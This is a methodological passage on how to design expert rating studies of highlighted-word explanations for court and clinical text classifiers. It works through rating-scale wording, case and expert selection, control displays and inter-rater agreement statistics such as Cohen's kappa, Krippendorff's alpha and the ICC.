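Ratings are also ambiguous when the model's prediction is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a violation and the display marks the words that led to the error. The lawyer could give a 2 because the marked words explain the error, or a -2 because no words in the case could justify the prediction. Jayaram and Allaway avoided this problem by using only comments that both classifiers had classified correctly. T.Y.S.S and colleagues selected cases by article and outcome, and their models made many errors. When the models had to separate the violated articles from those that applicants had invoked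 without success, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were only about 0.6.

Predictions of "no violation" are also hard to explain with highlights, since the best argument for them may be that something is missing from the facts, and a display can't highlight missing text. Sometimes the facts do contain relevant text, such as a description of the authorities' efforts to bring national law into line with the Convention. But a lawyer who looks only for signs of mistreatment will find those highlights insufficient.

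The irrelevance question has at least three readings. In the invented sentence "In March police beat the handcuffed applicant until he fainted", the display with a threshold of 0.05 marked five of the ten words. The lawyer considered six of the ten irrelevant, including two of the marked words, "March" and "applicant".

| Reading of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many marked words are irrelevant? | 2 |
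| What share of the marked words is irrelevant? | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| What share of the irrelevant words is marked? | 2 of 6, or 33% |

T.Y.S.S and colleagues asked how many irrelevant tokens the model focuses on, which suggests the count. Jayaram and Allaway's wording, "how often irrelevant words are selected", could mean any of the three. The choice can change which model rates better. Suppose the plain model marks 20 words, 8 of them irrelevant, and the deconfounded model marks 60, 15 of them irrelevant. The plain model is better by the count (8 against 15), but the deconfounded model is better by the share of marked words (25% against 40%). If Ichim counted in some cases and estimated shares in others, this could help explain why her irrelevance ratings changed so little.

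Raters also need to know when a word is irrelevant. Crowd workers in the study of comments often selected phrases such as "no one here", and on average 44% of the words they considered important were stopwords, common words that language software often discards. A rater who treats every "no" and "the" as irrelevant would penalise displays that match what people select. Context matters too, because words in a display appear inside sentences, whereas Ichim had judged the words on her list in isolation.

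The irrelevance scale is easy to use backwards. The natural answer to "How many irrelevant tokens?" is a high number if there are many, but T.Y.S.S and colleagues scored the scale so that a higher number was better. If the expert once entered 2 where she meant -2, the model's average over 40 cases would rise by 0.1, two thirds of the reported improvement. There is no sign that this happened, but nobody could detect such a slip from the published averages.

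Neither paper describes the individual points on the rating scales. On the scale from -2 to 2, a sufficiency rating of 0 might mean that about half the evidence is marked, that the marked evidence is barely adequate, or that the rater can't decide. Readers therefore can't tell from the plain model's average of 0.150 how much of the evidence was marked or whether it was adequate. Two lawyers who agree completely about a display may also choose different numbers for it, and they will then appear to disagree in an agreement statistic.

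### Scales with described steps

Some researchers have described every step. Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, studied software that decides from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient has a certain condition, such as advanced heart disease. They compared a neural network that reads the text directly with a model that works on medical concepts extracted from it. For each of ten conditions they took the five features that mattered most to each model, which gave 50 phrases from the network and 50 concepts from the other model. Clinicians rated how closely each was related to the condition:

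| Rating | Description, in shortened form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the condition | |
| 1 | Associated with it in clinical experience, but not directly related | Alcohol abuse, for a psychiatric disorder |
| 2 | Connected with it, but not a definite sign | A medication |
| 3 | A direct sign of it, or very relevant | A history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, for advanced lung disease |

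The network's phrases received an average rating of 2.44 and the concepts 1.9, over 300 ratings in all. Going by the descriptions of the scale's steps, the typical concept was connected with the condition without being a definite sign of it, and the typical phrase fell between that and a direct sign. The lists of features fit these averages. For advanced heart disease, the network's phrases included "severe global left ventricular hypokinesis", which describes a weakly contracting heart, while the concepts included "Heart" and "Magnesium".

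The description of step 3 combines two ideas, although a phrase can be very relevant without being a direct sign. The clinicians already knew the researchers' definitions of the conditions because they had helped label the discharge summaries. Other clinicians might need longer instructions. Gehrmann and colleagues didn't tell the raters which model had produced a feature, but raw phrases such as "EF 20 30" look quite different from tidy concept names.

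Their scale would suit the irrelevance question better than the sufficiency question. The clinicians judged one phrase at a time, without the surrounding text, and every phrase in a set can be relevant while the set still omits the most important fact. Some clinicians also said that longer phrases were more helpful, because the neighbouring words showed that "depression" came from a list of diagnoses.

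In the CLIX-M checklist for explanations in clinical software, Brankovic and colleagues label every step on their rating scales but describe hardly any. Relevance, for example, runs from "very irrelevant" through "irrelevant" and "relevant" to "very relevant". This scale has no midpoint, so a clinician has to decide whether the explanation is relevant or not. However, she must judge for herself how "relevant" differs from "very relevant".

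Their advice on using the scales is more helpful. They recommend treating the answers as ordered categories, having several experts rate because expert reasoning varies, and setting the threshold for an acceptable explanation according to its purpose. They also consider it meaningless to add up ratings of different attributes, except to get a general impression. This applies to sufficiency and irrelevance, because a display that marks the whole text and one that marks a single good word could both get a total of 0.

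A scale can also describe what the rater is able to do. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models*, asked people to mark the words needed to guess a hidden word in a text. A rationale was sufficient if a person could make the correct prediction from it alone. The three ratings were "unable", "probably able" and "definitely able" to do so, which makes clear that the prediction is the person's and not the model's.

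Their second criterion, compactness, differs from irrelevance. A rationale is compact only if removing any of its words would change the prediction or make it harder to reach. If the facts of a court case describe the same beating twice and a display marks both passages, one is redundant but both are relevant, and a lawyer might welcome the confirmation. A question about irrelevance should therefore include an instruction not to penalise repetition.

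### A possible rewording

The wording below tries to remove these ambiguities. The expert reads the whole fact section before seeing the display, which names one article and the outcome the model predicted for it. Her instructions could read as follows:

> Accept the predicted outcome for the purpose of this exercise, even if you disagree with it. Use the unmarked text only to understand what the marked words refer to. A marked word is relevant if it helps to state a fact that a lawyer could cite for or against the predicted outcome. Repeated facts are relevant, and so are small words that belong to a relevant phrase, such as "not".

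The sufficiency question is: *How does the best argument for the predicted outcome that uses only the marked facts compare with the best argument that uses all the facts?*

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | It is just as strong. |
| 1 | It is slightly weaker, because minor facts are missing. |
| 0 | It is much weaker, because at least one important fact is missing. |
| -1 | The marked words state some supporting facts, but too few for an argument. |
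| -2 | The marked words state no supporting facts. |

The irrelevance question is: *What share of the marked words is irrelevant?*

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 2 | At most 5% |
| 1 | More than 5%, up to 25% |
| 0 | More than 25%, up to 50% |
| -1 | More than 50%, up to 75% |
| -2 | More than 75% |

The expert should see only the answers, listed from best to worst for both questions, so that she can't mistake the direction of a scale. The software can assign the scores afterwards. The screen can also show the number of marked words, so she only has to estimate how many are irrelevant.

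Suppose the model predicts, for the invented sentence, a violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The display marks "March", "police", "beat", "applicant" and "fainted", so 40% of the marked words are irrelevant and the irrelevance score is 0. Because the display leaves out "handcuffed", a lawyer who considers the handcuffs a minor fact would give 1 for sufficiency, and one who considers them important would give 0. The lawyers still disagree, but the descriptions make it clear that they disagree about the importance of the handcuffs.

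The sufficiency question compares the marked facts with all the facts because some cases are weak. If the full text supports only a weak argument for the predicted outcome, a display that contains the whole argument still deserves a 2. Experts should also be able to give a separate answer, outside the scale, in two situations. The first is when the full text offers no argument for the predicted outcome, which may happen when the model is wrong. The second is when the display marks nothing, so there is no share of marked words to estimate.

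The share of irrelevant words is a poor measure for a study that looks for shortcuts. If "March" is the only irrelevant word among 60 marked words, the share is less than 2%, and the display gets the top rating even if that word determined the prediction. Such a study should also ask the expert to list every marked word that should not influence the outcome. If readers' time is the main concern, the number of irrelevant words may be more useful than their share, because readers have to read them all.

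Nobody has tested this wording, and lawyers may still interpret "important fact" differently, so researchers should first try it on cases they won't include in the results. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, piloted their own questions about whether the extracts from a case, taken together, support a violation and are sufficient to establish it. Four legal experts labelled pilot decisions separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They needed four rounds and twelve decisions to settle on a final version.

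## Choosing the cases, the experts and the display

After settling on the questions, researchers choose which cases to use, who rates them and what the raters see. Each choice can change the average rating even when the model stays the same.

### Cases

A random sample contains few cases of rare kinds. T.Y.S.S and colleagues instead chose equal numbers of cases for each article and outcome, which avoids this problem but distorts the overall average. Researchers can correct the average by weighting each group by its share of the data. Suppose fair-trial cases make up 60% of the data and have an average rating of 1.0, while all other cases average 0. If experts rate equal numbers of cases from the two groups, the unweighted average is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.6. However, if they rate only a few cases from a common group, weighting magnifies the effect of a single unusual case.

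Researchers can also group cases by a suspected shortcut. In one of the court datasets, many "no violation" cases are complaints that the court rejected on formal grounds. Almost all of these begin with a standard sentence saying who represented the applicant, so the word "represented" predicts the outcome. For their gold highlights, T.Y.S.S and colleagues chose one case with this word and one without it for each violated article. In a rating study, the same grouping would show whether the irrelevance rating is worse when the word is present.

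Many studies leave out wrong predictions. Jayaram and Allaway did, and so did Shen, Wu and colleagues in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), where people guessed from extracts whether a film review was favourable. Leaving them out makes the ratings easier to interpret, but the study can't show what the highlights look like when the model is wrong, which is when users need them most. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 40 cases contains about eight errors, too few for a reliable average. To avoid this, a study can draw 20 correct and 20 wrong predictions and report their ratings separately.

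Researchers should choose the cases before they look at the displays. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians about explanations of a model that uses admission notes to predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They first checked that their examples contained nothing obviously incorrect or irrelevant. This check may be reasonable for studying which format clinicians prefer, but it would bias irrelevance ratings by removing the worst displays.

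Finally, an expert may give too high a sufficiency rating if she remembers the judgment. T.Y.S.S and colleagues decided not to compare their models' predictions with their expert's because of such familiarity. The simplest remedy is to ask the expert after each case whether she recognised it, and to replace the case if she did. However, the cases experts recognise are mostly leading judgments, so the remaining sample will contain a larger share of routine cases than the court's case law does.

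### Experts

The raters' specialism should match the decision. Hou and Wang recruited clinicians through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and required either more than two years of clinical experience or two years of medical school. Of these clinicians, 78% were nurses and 9% were doctors, so their answers reflect the views of a mixed group, and intensive-care doctors might judge the same highlights differently. In law, a general practitioner may not know which facts matter under a particular article of the Convention, while a Strasbourg specialist will know but will also recognise more of the cases.

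Training on pilot cases helps experts use the scale consistently from the start. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, gave their raters no practice because they wanted to see how ratings change with experience, and the ratings rose throughout the session of 150 sentences. Pilot displays should therefore range from very bad to very good, so that experts don't reserve the ends of the scale for displays they haven't seen yet. However, if the trainer explains which words are relevant, the experts may agree only because they have all adopted the trainer's opinion. They should instead practise using the scale and discuss the instructions, without the model's builders in the room.

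The experts who rate the explanations should be independent of the project, which requires more than excluding co-authors. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads transcripts of clinical interviews and predicts whether a young person is at high risk of psychosis. The researchers developed new explanation formats with clinicians, then asked 28 clinical experts to rate them alongside two standard formats. In the questionnaire, they told the experts that the system was more than 90% accurate and that the work was "very exciting", and offered them a role in the paper as clinical advisors. The responses were anonymous, but an introduction like this can raise every rating, and experts who hope to join a project have a reason to rate it generously. A neutral introduction from someone outside the team, with a fixed payment instead of a role in the paper, avoids both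 problems.

### What the expert knows about the case

The expert normally has to see the model's prediction to judge whether the evidence for it is sufficient. Researchers can also hide the prediction at first and ask her to guess it from the marked words, as Shen, Wu and colleagues did with film reviews. A correct guess is evidence that the marked words are sufficient, and it doesn't depend on how she uses a rating scale. But in a court dataset where most cases end in a violation, she could often guess correctly without reading anything, so this test needs equal numbers of cases with each outcome.

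The true outcome should stay hidden until the expert has finished rating. If she knows that the court found no violation, she may judge the evidence for a violation to be weaker than she otherwise would. Hiding the outcome completely is difficult in this field. Court staff write the fact section during the proceedings and finalise it only after the decision, so T.Y.S.S and colleagues warn that the decision may have influenced the text.

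Whether to show experts the full text depends on what they are asked to judge. In the study mentioned earlier, from *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018), a physician saw each of 100 predicted codes with its description and one short extract from the discharge summary per method, without the methods' names. He could judge whether an extract explained the code, but not whether it left out something more important. An expert who reads the full text can notice omissions, but she may also fill gaps in the marked passages without realising it. If there is time, she can rate the marked words alone, then again after reading everything. If the second rating is much lower, the highlights looked complete only because she didn't know what was missing.

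### How much text to mark

Suppose a fact section has 1,000 tokens, and a lawyer considers 120 of them relevant. One classifier and one attribution method produce a single list of scores, and the researchers mark the top 5%, 15% or 40% of the tokens. The numbers in the table are invented, and the ratings use the scales proposed in the previous section.

| Share marked | Tokens marked | Relevant tokens among them | Relevant tokens covered | Marked tokens that are irrelevant | Sufficiency rating | Irrelevance rating (higher is better) |
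|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 33% | 20% | -1 | 1 |
| 15% | 150 | 90 | 75% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 400 | 116 | 97% | 71% | 2 | -1 |

The sufficiency rating rises by three steps and the irrelevance rating falls by two, although the model has not changed. By comparison, deconfounding raised the court classifier's average sufficiency rating by 0.40. Researchers who mark 5% of the text for one model and 15% for another could easily mistake the difference in length for a difference in quality.

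A fixed score threshold allows this, because one model's scores may be larger or more evenly spread than another's. Marking the same share of tokens for every model prevents it, but forces a method to mark irrelevant words when a case depends on a single sentence. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) lets the length vary from text to text, up to a fixed limit. Its rationales were shorter than the limit on average, by about one token on short texts and about 20 tokens in one comparison on longer ones. Variable length suits a finished product better than a comparison of models, because it lets the models differ in length again. For a comparison, the best option is to rate both models at the same two or three shares. If one model is better at every share, the result doesn't depend on the cutoff.

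Very short highlights may give readers almost no useful information. Shen, Wu and colleagues produced extracts containing 10% to 50% of each of 100 film reviews, and compared them with random words from the same reviews, selected to match the extracts' length and take continuity into account. At 10%, people guessed the model's label correctly 61% of the time from the extracts and 63% of the time from the random words. At 40%, they did clearly better with the extracts, with F1 scores of about 0.8 compared with 0.7. Showing more than 40% of the text helped little.

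This does not make 40% a target for court cases, because their fact sections are much longer than film reviews and may contain far more background. Shen, Wu and colleagues also trained a separate model for each length, so their five conditions differ in the model as well as the amount of text. But the result at 10% suggests that when a display marks only a few words, its sufficiency rating may be low because of the cutoff, even if the model uses the right evidence.

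### Scattered words and whole passages

Two displays with the same number of marked words can get different ratings if one marks single words and the other marks whole phrases. Namazov and colleagues had a legal expert judge extracts from ten court cases. The extracts neither supported a violation nor sufficed to establish one in nine cases with one extraction method and in seven with the other, mainly because the expert often couldn't understand them. Many looked like broken snippets, and some stopped mid-sentence, just before the word that gave the fact its meaning.

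A second expert independently marked passages in the same cases. She chose 91 passages, each a whole paragraph or a long uninterrupted part of one, while the two methods produced 108 and 168. Her passages contained less text in total than the 168 did. Experts therefore want larger pieces of text, but not necessarily more text than a method marks.

Researchers could extend every mark to the whole phrase or sentence, but this can make the display less faithful. In the invented sentence about the beating, "handcuffed" scores only 0.03. Extending the mark on "beat" to "police beat the handcuffed applicant" would raise the sufficiency rating, but it would also suggest to the lawyer that the model took the handcuffs into account. If researchers extend the marks, they should use the same rule for every model and control, and have some displays rated with the original marks.

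### What readers see in the colours

People may misread the colours even when they are exactly right. In their main experiment, Schuff and colleagues showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from English online reviews. Every word had a red background, and a stronger red meant a higher score. They told the workers to treat the colours as an explanation of a sentiment classifier, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model.

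Schuff and colleagues drew the scores at random, separately for each worker, so long words were no more likely than short ones to get a strong colour. If workers rated long words higher at the same strength of colour, the difference had to come from how they read the display. The researchers used a statistical model of 7,442 ratings to estimate each factor's influence while allowing for differences between workers and sentences.

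The strength of the colour mattered most by far, so the workers generally understood the display. But several other factors affected their ratings. The table shows these factors and whether two further experiments confirmed them. In one, 25 German speakers rated words for a fact-checking task. In the other, 60 people saw English reviews with scores from integrated gradients instead of random scores.

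| Factor | Effect in the main experiment | German | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the word | Ratings rose up to about eight letters, then fell | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Length of the sentence | Lower ratings in longer sentences | Confirmed | Not found |
| Time in the session | Ratings rose from sentence to sentence | Confirmed | Not found |
| Colour compared with the other words | Lower ratings if other words had stronger colours | Not found | Confirmed |
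| Sentiment of the word | Higher ratings for strongly positive or negative words | Not tested | Not found |

Only the effect of word length appeared in all three experiments. Longer words have a larger coloured area, which probably explains why ratings rose with length at first, but not why they fell again for very long words. The effect of sentiment suggests that workers partly rated what they themselves considered important. One worker gave a full stop a 3 even though it was red, because they couldn't see why it would matter.

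A lawyer could discount a strongly coloured "March" in the same way, and the irrelevance rating would then miss the shortcut. Whether lawyers do this is unknown. The participants were lay readers who saw sentences of at most 11 tokens and were asked how important single words were, not whether a whole display was sufficient.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the experiment with integrated gradients. The first uses the statistical model from the main experiment to predict which words readers will overestimate or underestimate, and makes their colours weaker or stronger to compensate. This removed the effect of time in the session, but word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way. The second replaces the colours with a bar for each word. All bars have the same width and maximum height, so a long word no longer gets a larger coloured area. This removed the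 effect of word length, but not of time. Neither correction helped with most of the other factors, including the comparison with other words' colours.

A single uniform colour may be better for sufficiency and irrelevance ratings. Some of the crowd workers treated very light red as no colour, and two lawyers who interpreted it differently would disagree about which words are marked. A single colour avoids this disagreement, but it doesn't show which of the marked words influenced the model most. Whatever the colours, showing each expert the displays in a different random order keeps changes over the session from favouring one model.

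### Highlights and other formats

The format can matter more than the colours. Fong and colleagues derived all their formats from the scores of the same Shapley method, and the experts rated how interpretable each format was from 1 to 5.

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the most influential words | 2.18 |
| Text with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
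| Short narrative about one symptom | 4.08 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with a narrative | 4.32 |
| Narratives about several symptoms | 4.21 |

The last four formats did not differ significantly from each other, but all of them did significantly better than the first two. The clinicians' bar chart listed words without the sentences they came from, so its low rating doesn't contradict the success of bars in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues.

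The narratives also contain more than the scores. A language model wrote them from the passages about the most influential symptoms, and an automatic check found that about 7% of their statements contradicted the source. A clinician may find such a narrative easy to interpret because it is well written, which has little to do with how the classifier works.

This problem is greater in the survey by Hou and Wang. Clinicians compared a display of similar patients, a written explanation by GPT-4 and two kinds of highlights. Fifteen preferred the written explanation, and twelve preferred highlights from LIME, a method that fits a simple model near the input. The other highlights marked the 30% of words with the highest attention weights, and nobody ranked them first. Twenty-one clinicians complained that these highlights had little to do with the outcome, and some mentioned highlighted words such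 as "of" and "with".

GPT-4 received the admission note and the predicted outcome, and was asked for the three best reasons for and against that outcome. It had no access to the calculations of the model that made the prediction, so its reasons may differ from the model's. The LIME and attention highlights differed in colour as well as method, since LIME used two colours and attention used one. A study that compares models or attribution methods should therefore use the same format throughout.

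### Controls

An average sufficiency rating of 0.3 is hard to interpret without a lower and an upper reference point, which two additional kinds of display provide. The experts should rate these displays mixed in with the others, without knowing which is which.

The first is a random display that marks as many tokens as the model's display does. Its runs of marked words should also be equally long. People rarely mark text in scattered pieces, so an expert could recognise a scattered random display at a glance and rate it low for its appearance. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) analyses the highlights of ordinary readers in 120 web documents. In those documents, 54.9% of the marked sentences had a marked neighbour, compared with 25.3% when the same number of sentences was marked at random. Software can create the random display by taking the runs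 from the model's display, for example one run of twelve words and three runs of four, and moving them to random places in the same text.

The second is a display of passages that another expert has marked. She should see the same prediction and have the same word limit. Her highlights' ratings show how high a score can realistically go, since even good lawyers disagree about which facts matter. The table gives invented average sufficiency ratings for four possible results.

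| Random | Model | Another expert | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| -1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | The model's highlights cover more evidence than chance would, but less than a lawyer's. |
| -1.2 | -1.1 | 1.5 | The raters can recognise good highlights, and the model's are no better than chance. |
| -1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The model's highlights look as sufficient as a lawyer's, but lawyers disagree with each other or the word limit is too low. |
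| 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | The ratings hardly distinguish good highlights from bad ones, perhaps because the displays mark too much text or the raters are too lenient. |

Without the controls, the first and third results would look the same, because the model's value is 0.3 in both. The fourth would look like a success if the study reported only the model's 1.1.

A third control is a simple program that ignores the model, like the imaginary one that marks words from a list of violent acts. Mullenbach and colleagues included such a program, which chose the extract most similar to the official description of the medical code. The physician rated 48 of its extracts informative and 20 highly informative, compared with 46 and 22 of the neural network's. The program had an advantage because the study left out cases where no words matched the description. Still, it got nearly the same ratings as the network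 without using a classifier, so the ratings are no evidence that the network used the text it highlighted.

Repeated items test whether an expert rates consistently. The software shows her some displays a second time without telling her, preferably days later, so that she is less likely to remember her first answer. If her second ratings are sometimes higher and sometimes lower, single ratings are noisy and the study needs more of them. If they are mostly higher, her standard has changed, as it did among the crowd workers. Identical ratings show that she is consistent, but she could be consistently wrong or may have remembered her first answers.

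With two models, a random display and another expert's highlights, each case has four displays. An expert who rates all four gradually learns the case and can compare the displays directly, which is a problem. Shen, Wu and colleagues divided their workers into groups so that nobody saw the same review twice. Four lawyers could rate 40 cases in a similar way. Each lawyer would see every case once, with ten displays of each kind, and the kinds would rotate so that the four lawyers together rate all 160 displays. A strict lawyer would then lower the averages of all four kinds about equally. But each display would have only one rating, so to measure how far the lawyers agree, the study would also need a separate set of displays that all of them rate.

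## Measuring agreement between experts

When one expert rates all the displays, nobody can tell how much of a rating comes from the display and how much from the expert. It helps to think of each rating as a sum:

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \text{strictness} + \text{taste} + \text{noise}$$

Strictness is how much higher or lower an expert rates every display than her colleagues do. Taste is her preference for a certain kind of display, such as one that marks whole phrases. Noise is how much her rating would change if she rated the same display again.

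T.Y.S.S and colleagues had one expert, whose sufficiency ratings averaged 0.15 for the plain court classifier and 0.55 for the deconfounded one. A lawyer who was half a step stricter on every case would have given averages of -0.35 and 0.05. The difference between the models would still be 0.40, so strictness has little effect on a comparison. Taste can affect it more, because if the expert likes long marked stretches, the 0.40 may be due more to that preference than to the classifiers. Rating more cases averages out the noise but does not remove the effects of her strictness or taste. To estimate these, a study needs at least one more expert who rates the same displays independently.

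### Ten displays, worked by hand

Suppose two lawyers rate the sufficiency of ten displays from -2 to 2:

| Display | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | -2 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

**Exact agreement** is the share of displays with identical ratings. The lawyers agree on displays 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, so their exact agreement is 50%. This measure does not correct for chance agreement, and it treats a one-step difference the same as a four-step difference.

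**Cohen's kappa** allows for luck. It asks how often the lawyers would agree if each kept her own mix of ratings but assigned them to displays at random. Expert 1 used the five steps, from -2 to 2, for 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2 displays, and expert 2 for 0, 2, 2, 4 and 2. The expected agreement is:

$$P_e = \frac{1 \times 0 + 2 \times 2 + 2 \times 2 + 3 \times 4 + 2 \times 2}{100} = 0.24$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that was possible:

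$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.50 - 0.24}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.34$$

It treats the steps as unordered categories, as if -2 and 2 were no further apart than 1 and 2.

**Weighted kappa** uses the order. It compares the average disagreement on the displays with the average disagreement under random assignment:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

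Quadratic weights measure each disagreement as the squared difference between the two ratings. Five of the ten displays have a difference of 1 and the rest have none, so the observed average is 0.5. Pairing each of expert 1's ratings with each of expert 2's gives 100 pairs, whose squared differences total 274, or 2.74 per pair. Quadratic kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5 / 2.74, or about 0.82. Linear weights use the absolute differences, which average 1.30 over the 100 pairs, and give a kappa of 0.62. Both versions treat the steps on the rating scale as equally far apart.

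**Krippendorff's alpha** has the same form but pools everyone's ratings to calculate the expected disagreement. It therefore treats the experts as interchangeable, and it works with any number of them, even if some ratings are missing. The version for ordered scales replaces each step with its average rank among all the ratings. In the example, the 20 ratings give the five steps ranks of 1, 3.5, 7.5, 13 and 18.5. A disagreement between 1 and 2 counts as 5.5 squared, but one between -2 and -1 counts as only 2.5 squared, because few ratings lie at that end. The observed average is 11.3 and the expected average is 65.5, so alpha is about 0.83. This version doesn't assume equal steps, but the distances depend on the sample, so adding displays can change how much an earlier disagreement counts.

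The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) estimates what share of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the displays. It assumes that the ratings are numbers with equal steps and that the noise is about the same for every display. A version called ICC(3,1) ignores differences in strictness. For two experts it is twice the covariance of their ratings divided by the sum of their variances:

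$$\text{ICC}(3,1) = \frac{2 \times 1.12}{1.61 + 1.04} \approx 0.85$$

ICC(2,1) counts a difference in strictness between the experts as disagreement and gives 0.83. Quadratic kappa treats this difference in much the same way. Expert 1's average rating is 0.3 and expert 2's is 0.6. Adding the squared difference between these averages, 0.09, to the denominator above gives 0.82 again.

### Which figure to report

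All five disagreements in the example are one step apart on the scale. Unweighted kappa counts them as complete disagreements, whereas quadratic kappa compares them with the differences of two, three or four steps that random assignment would often produce. The unweighted value, 0.34, therefore describes how well the lawyers agree on the exact step, and the quadratic value, 0.82, describes how closely their ratings follow each other along the scale. By a common rule of thumb, 0.34 is "fair" agreement and 0.82 is "almost perfect", which is a reason to distrust such labels when the coefficient isn't named.

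Published data also show that measured agreement can depend on the statistic used. *Large Language Models in Perioperative Antithrombotic Management* (2026) had two evaluators rate models' advice on blood-thinning drugs around surgery. For one model's advice on the type of anaesthesia, unweighted kappa was 0.393, quadratic kappa was 0.627 and ICC(2,1) was 0.631.

De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, compared coefficients on 118 biopsies that seven pathologists had each placed in one of five ordered categories. For the 21 pairs of pathologists, unweighted kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.63 and quadratic kappa from 0.40 to 0.84. The pair with the lowest values had average ratings of 2.65 and 1.76, so one pathologist diagnosed much more severe disease than the other. The ICC(3,1) for this pair, which does not account for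 the difference in average ratings, was 0.57.

For ratings where larger disagreements matter more, de Raadt and colleagues recommend the Pearson correlation, partly because critics consider the weights in weighted kappa arbitrary. In their data, it usually led to the same conclusion as quadratic kappa. But the correlation ignores whether one expert rates more strictly than another. If one lawyer rates four displays -1, 0, 1 and 2 and another rates them -2, -1, 0 and 1, the correlation is 1, although they never give the same rating. For the same ratings, quadratic kappa is 0.71 and unweighted kappa is -0.23.

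The choice of coefficient should therefore depend on the study's claim. If the study compares two models and every expert rates both, researchers can use ICC(3,1), since each expert's strictness affects both models alike. If the claim is that the highlights are sufficient, the coefficient needs to count differences in strictness as disagreement, because a stricter panel might have rated the same highlights insufficient. Quadratic kappa, ICC(2,1) and ordinal alpha all do this, and alpha is the most convenient if experts skip displays. Researchers should name the coefficient before they collect the ratings, so that they aren't tempted to choose one because it gives a more favorable value, such as the 0.82.

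Researchers should also publish the full table of paired ratings so that readers can calculate any agreement coefficient. A count of serious disagreements is useful too. In the study of blood-thinning drugs, the evaluators' ratings fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in only 12 of 1,903 pairs.

Ten displays are too few to estimate kappa precisely. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the unweighted kappa of 0.34 runs from about -0.07 to 0.75. With 40 displays and the same proportions, it would run from about 0.14 to 0.55. In *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* (2026), two experts never differed by more than one point and weighted kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, but the confidence intervals were also wide because there were so few prompts and raters.

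### When nearly all the ratings are the same

Suppose two lawyers call each of 40 displays either sufficient or insufficient, and agree on 36 of them. Kappa then depends on how the 36 are divided:

| | Mixed displays | Mostly good displays |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sufficient | 18 | 36 |
| Both say insufficient | 18 | 0 |
| Only expert 1 says sufficient | 2 | 2 |
| Only expert 2 says sufficient | 2 | 2 |
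| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | -0.05 |

In the right-hand column, each lawyer approves 95% of the displays, so they would agree on 90.5% even if they approved at random. They never rejected the same display, so they agreed slightly less often than that, and kappa is below zero. This doesn't show that the lawyers are poor judges, because with almost no bad displays in the set, they had little chance to show that they can recognise one.

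In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (2026), clinicians judged answers to simulated medical questions. Depending on the criterion, 65% to 79% of their judgements were positive, but the intraclass correlations ranged from -0.18 to 0.05. The paper attributes these values to substantial variability among the experts. The correlations may also be low because the answers were about equally good, since the coefficient depends on variation between answers.

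Some researchers use Gwet's AC1 in this situation. The handbook chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data* extends it to ordered scales. AC1 calculates chance agreement differently and gives 0.89 for the mostly good displays. Two lawyers who approved 95% of displays without reading them would get almost the same value, even though it looks more reasonable than the low kappa. For a study of highlights, the low kappa is the more useful warning, because it shows that these ratings can't separate good displays from bad ones.

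A better remedy is to include explanations of varying quality. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (2026) had three physicians rate 50 explanations of predicted deaths in intensive care, and aimed for ten at each of five quality levels set by a computed score. But the scores of the selected cases didn't match the planned levels, and a fault in the calculation made sodium appear to raise the risk for almost every patient.

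Adding random displays and experts' own highlights as controls increases the variety of displays, but it can also inflate the measured agreement. Suppose differences between a model's displays produce a variance of 0.5 and disagreement between experts produces another 0.5. The intraclass correlation is then 0.5 / 1 = 0.5. If the controls raise the variance between displays to 2, the correlation rises to 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, although the experts agree no more about the model's displays than before. Researchers should therefore also calculate agreement for the model's displays alone.

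### How many experts

Averaging several experts' ratings reduces the part that is peculiar to each of them. If *r* is the reliability of one expert's rating, such as an intraclass correlation, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* experts:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

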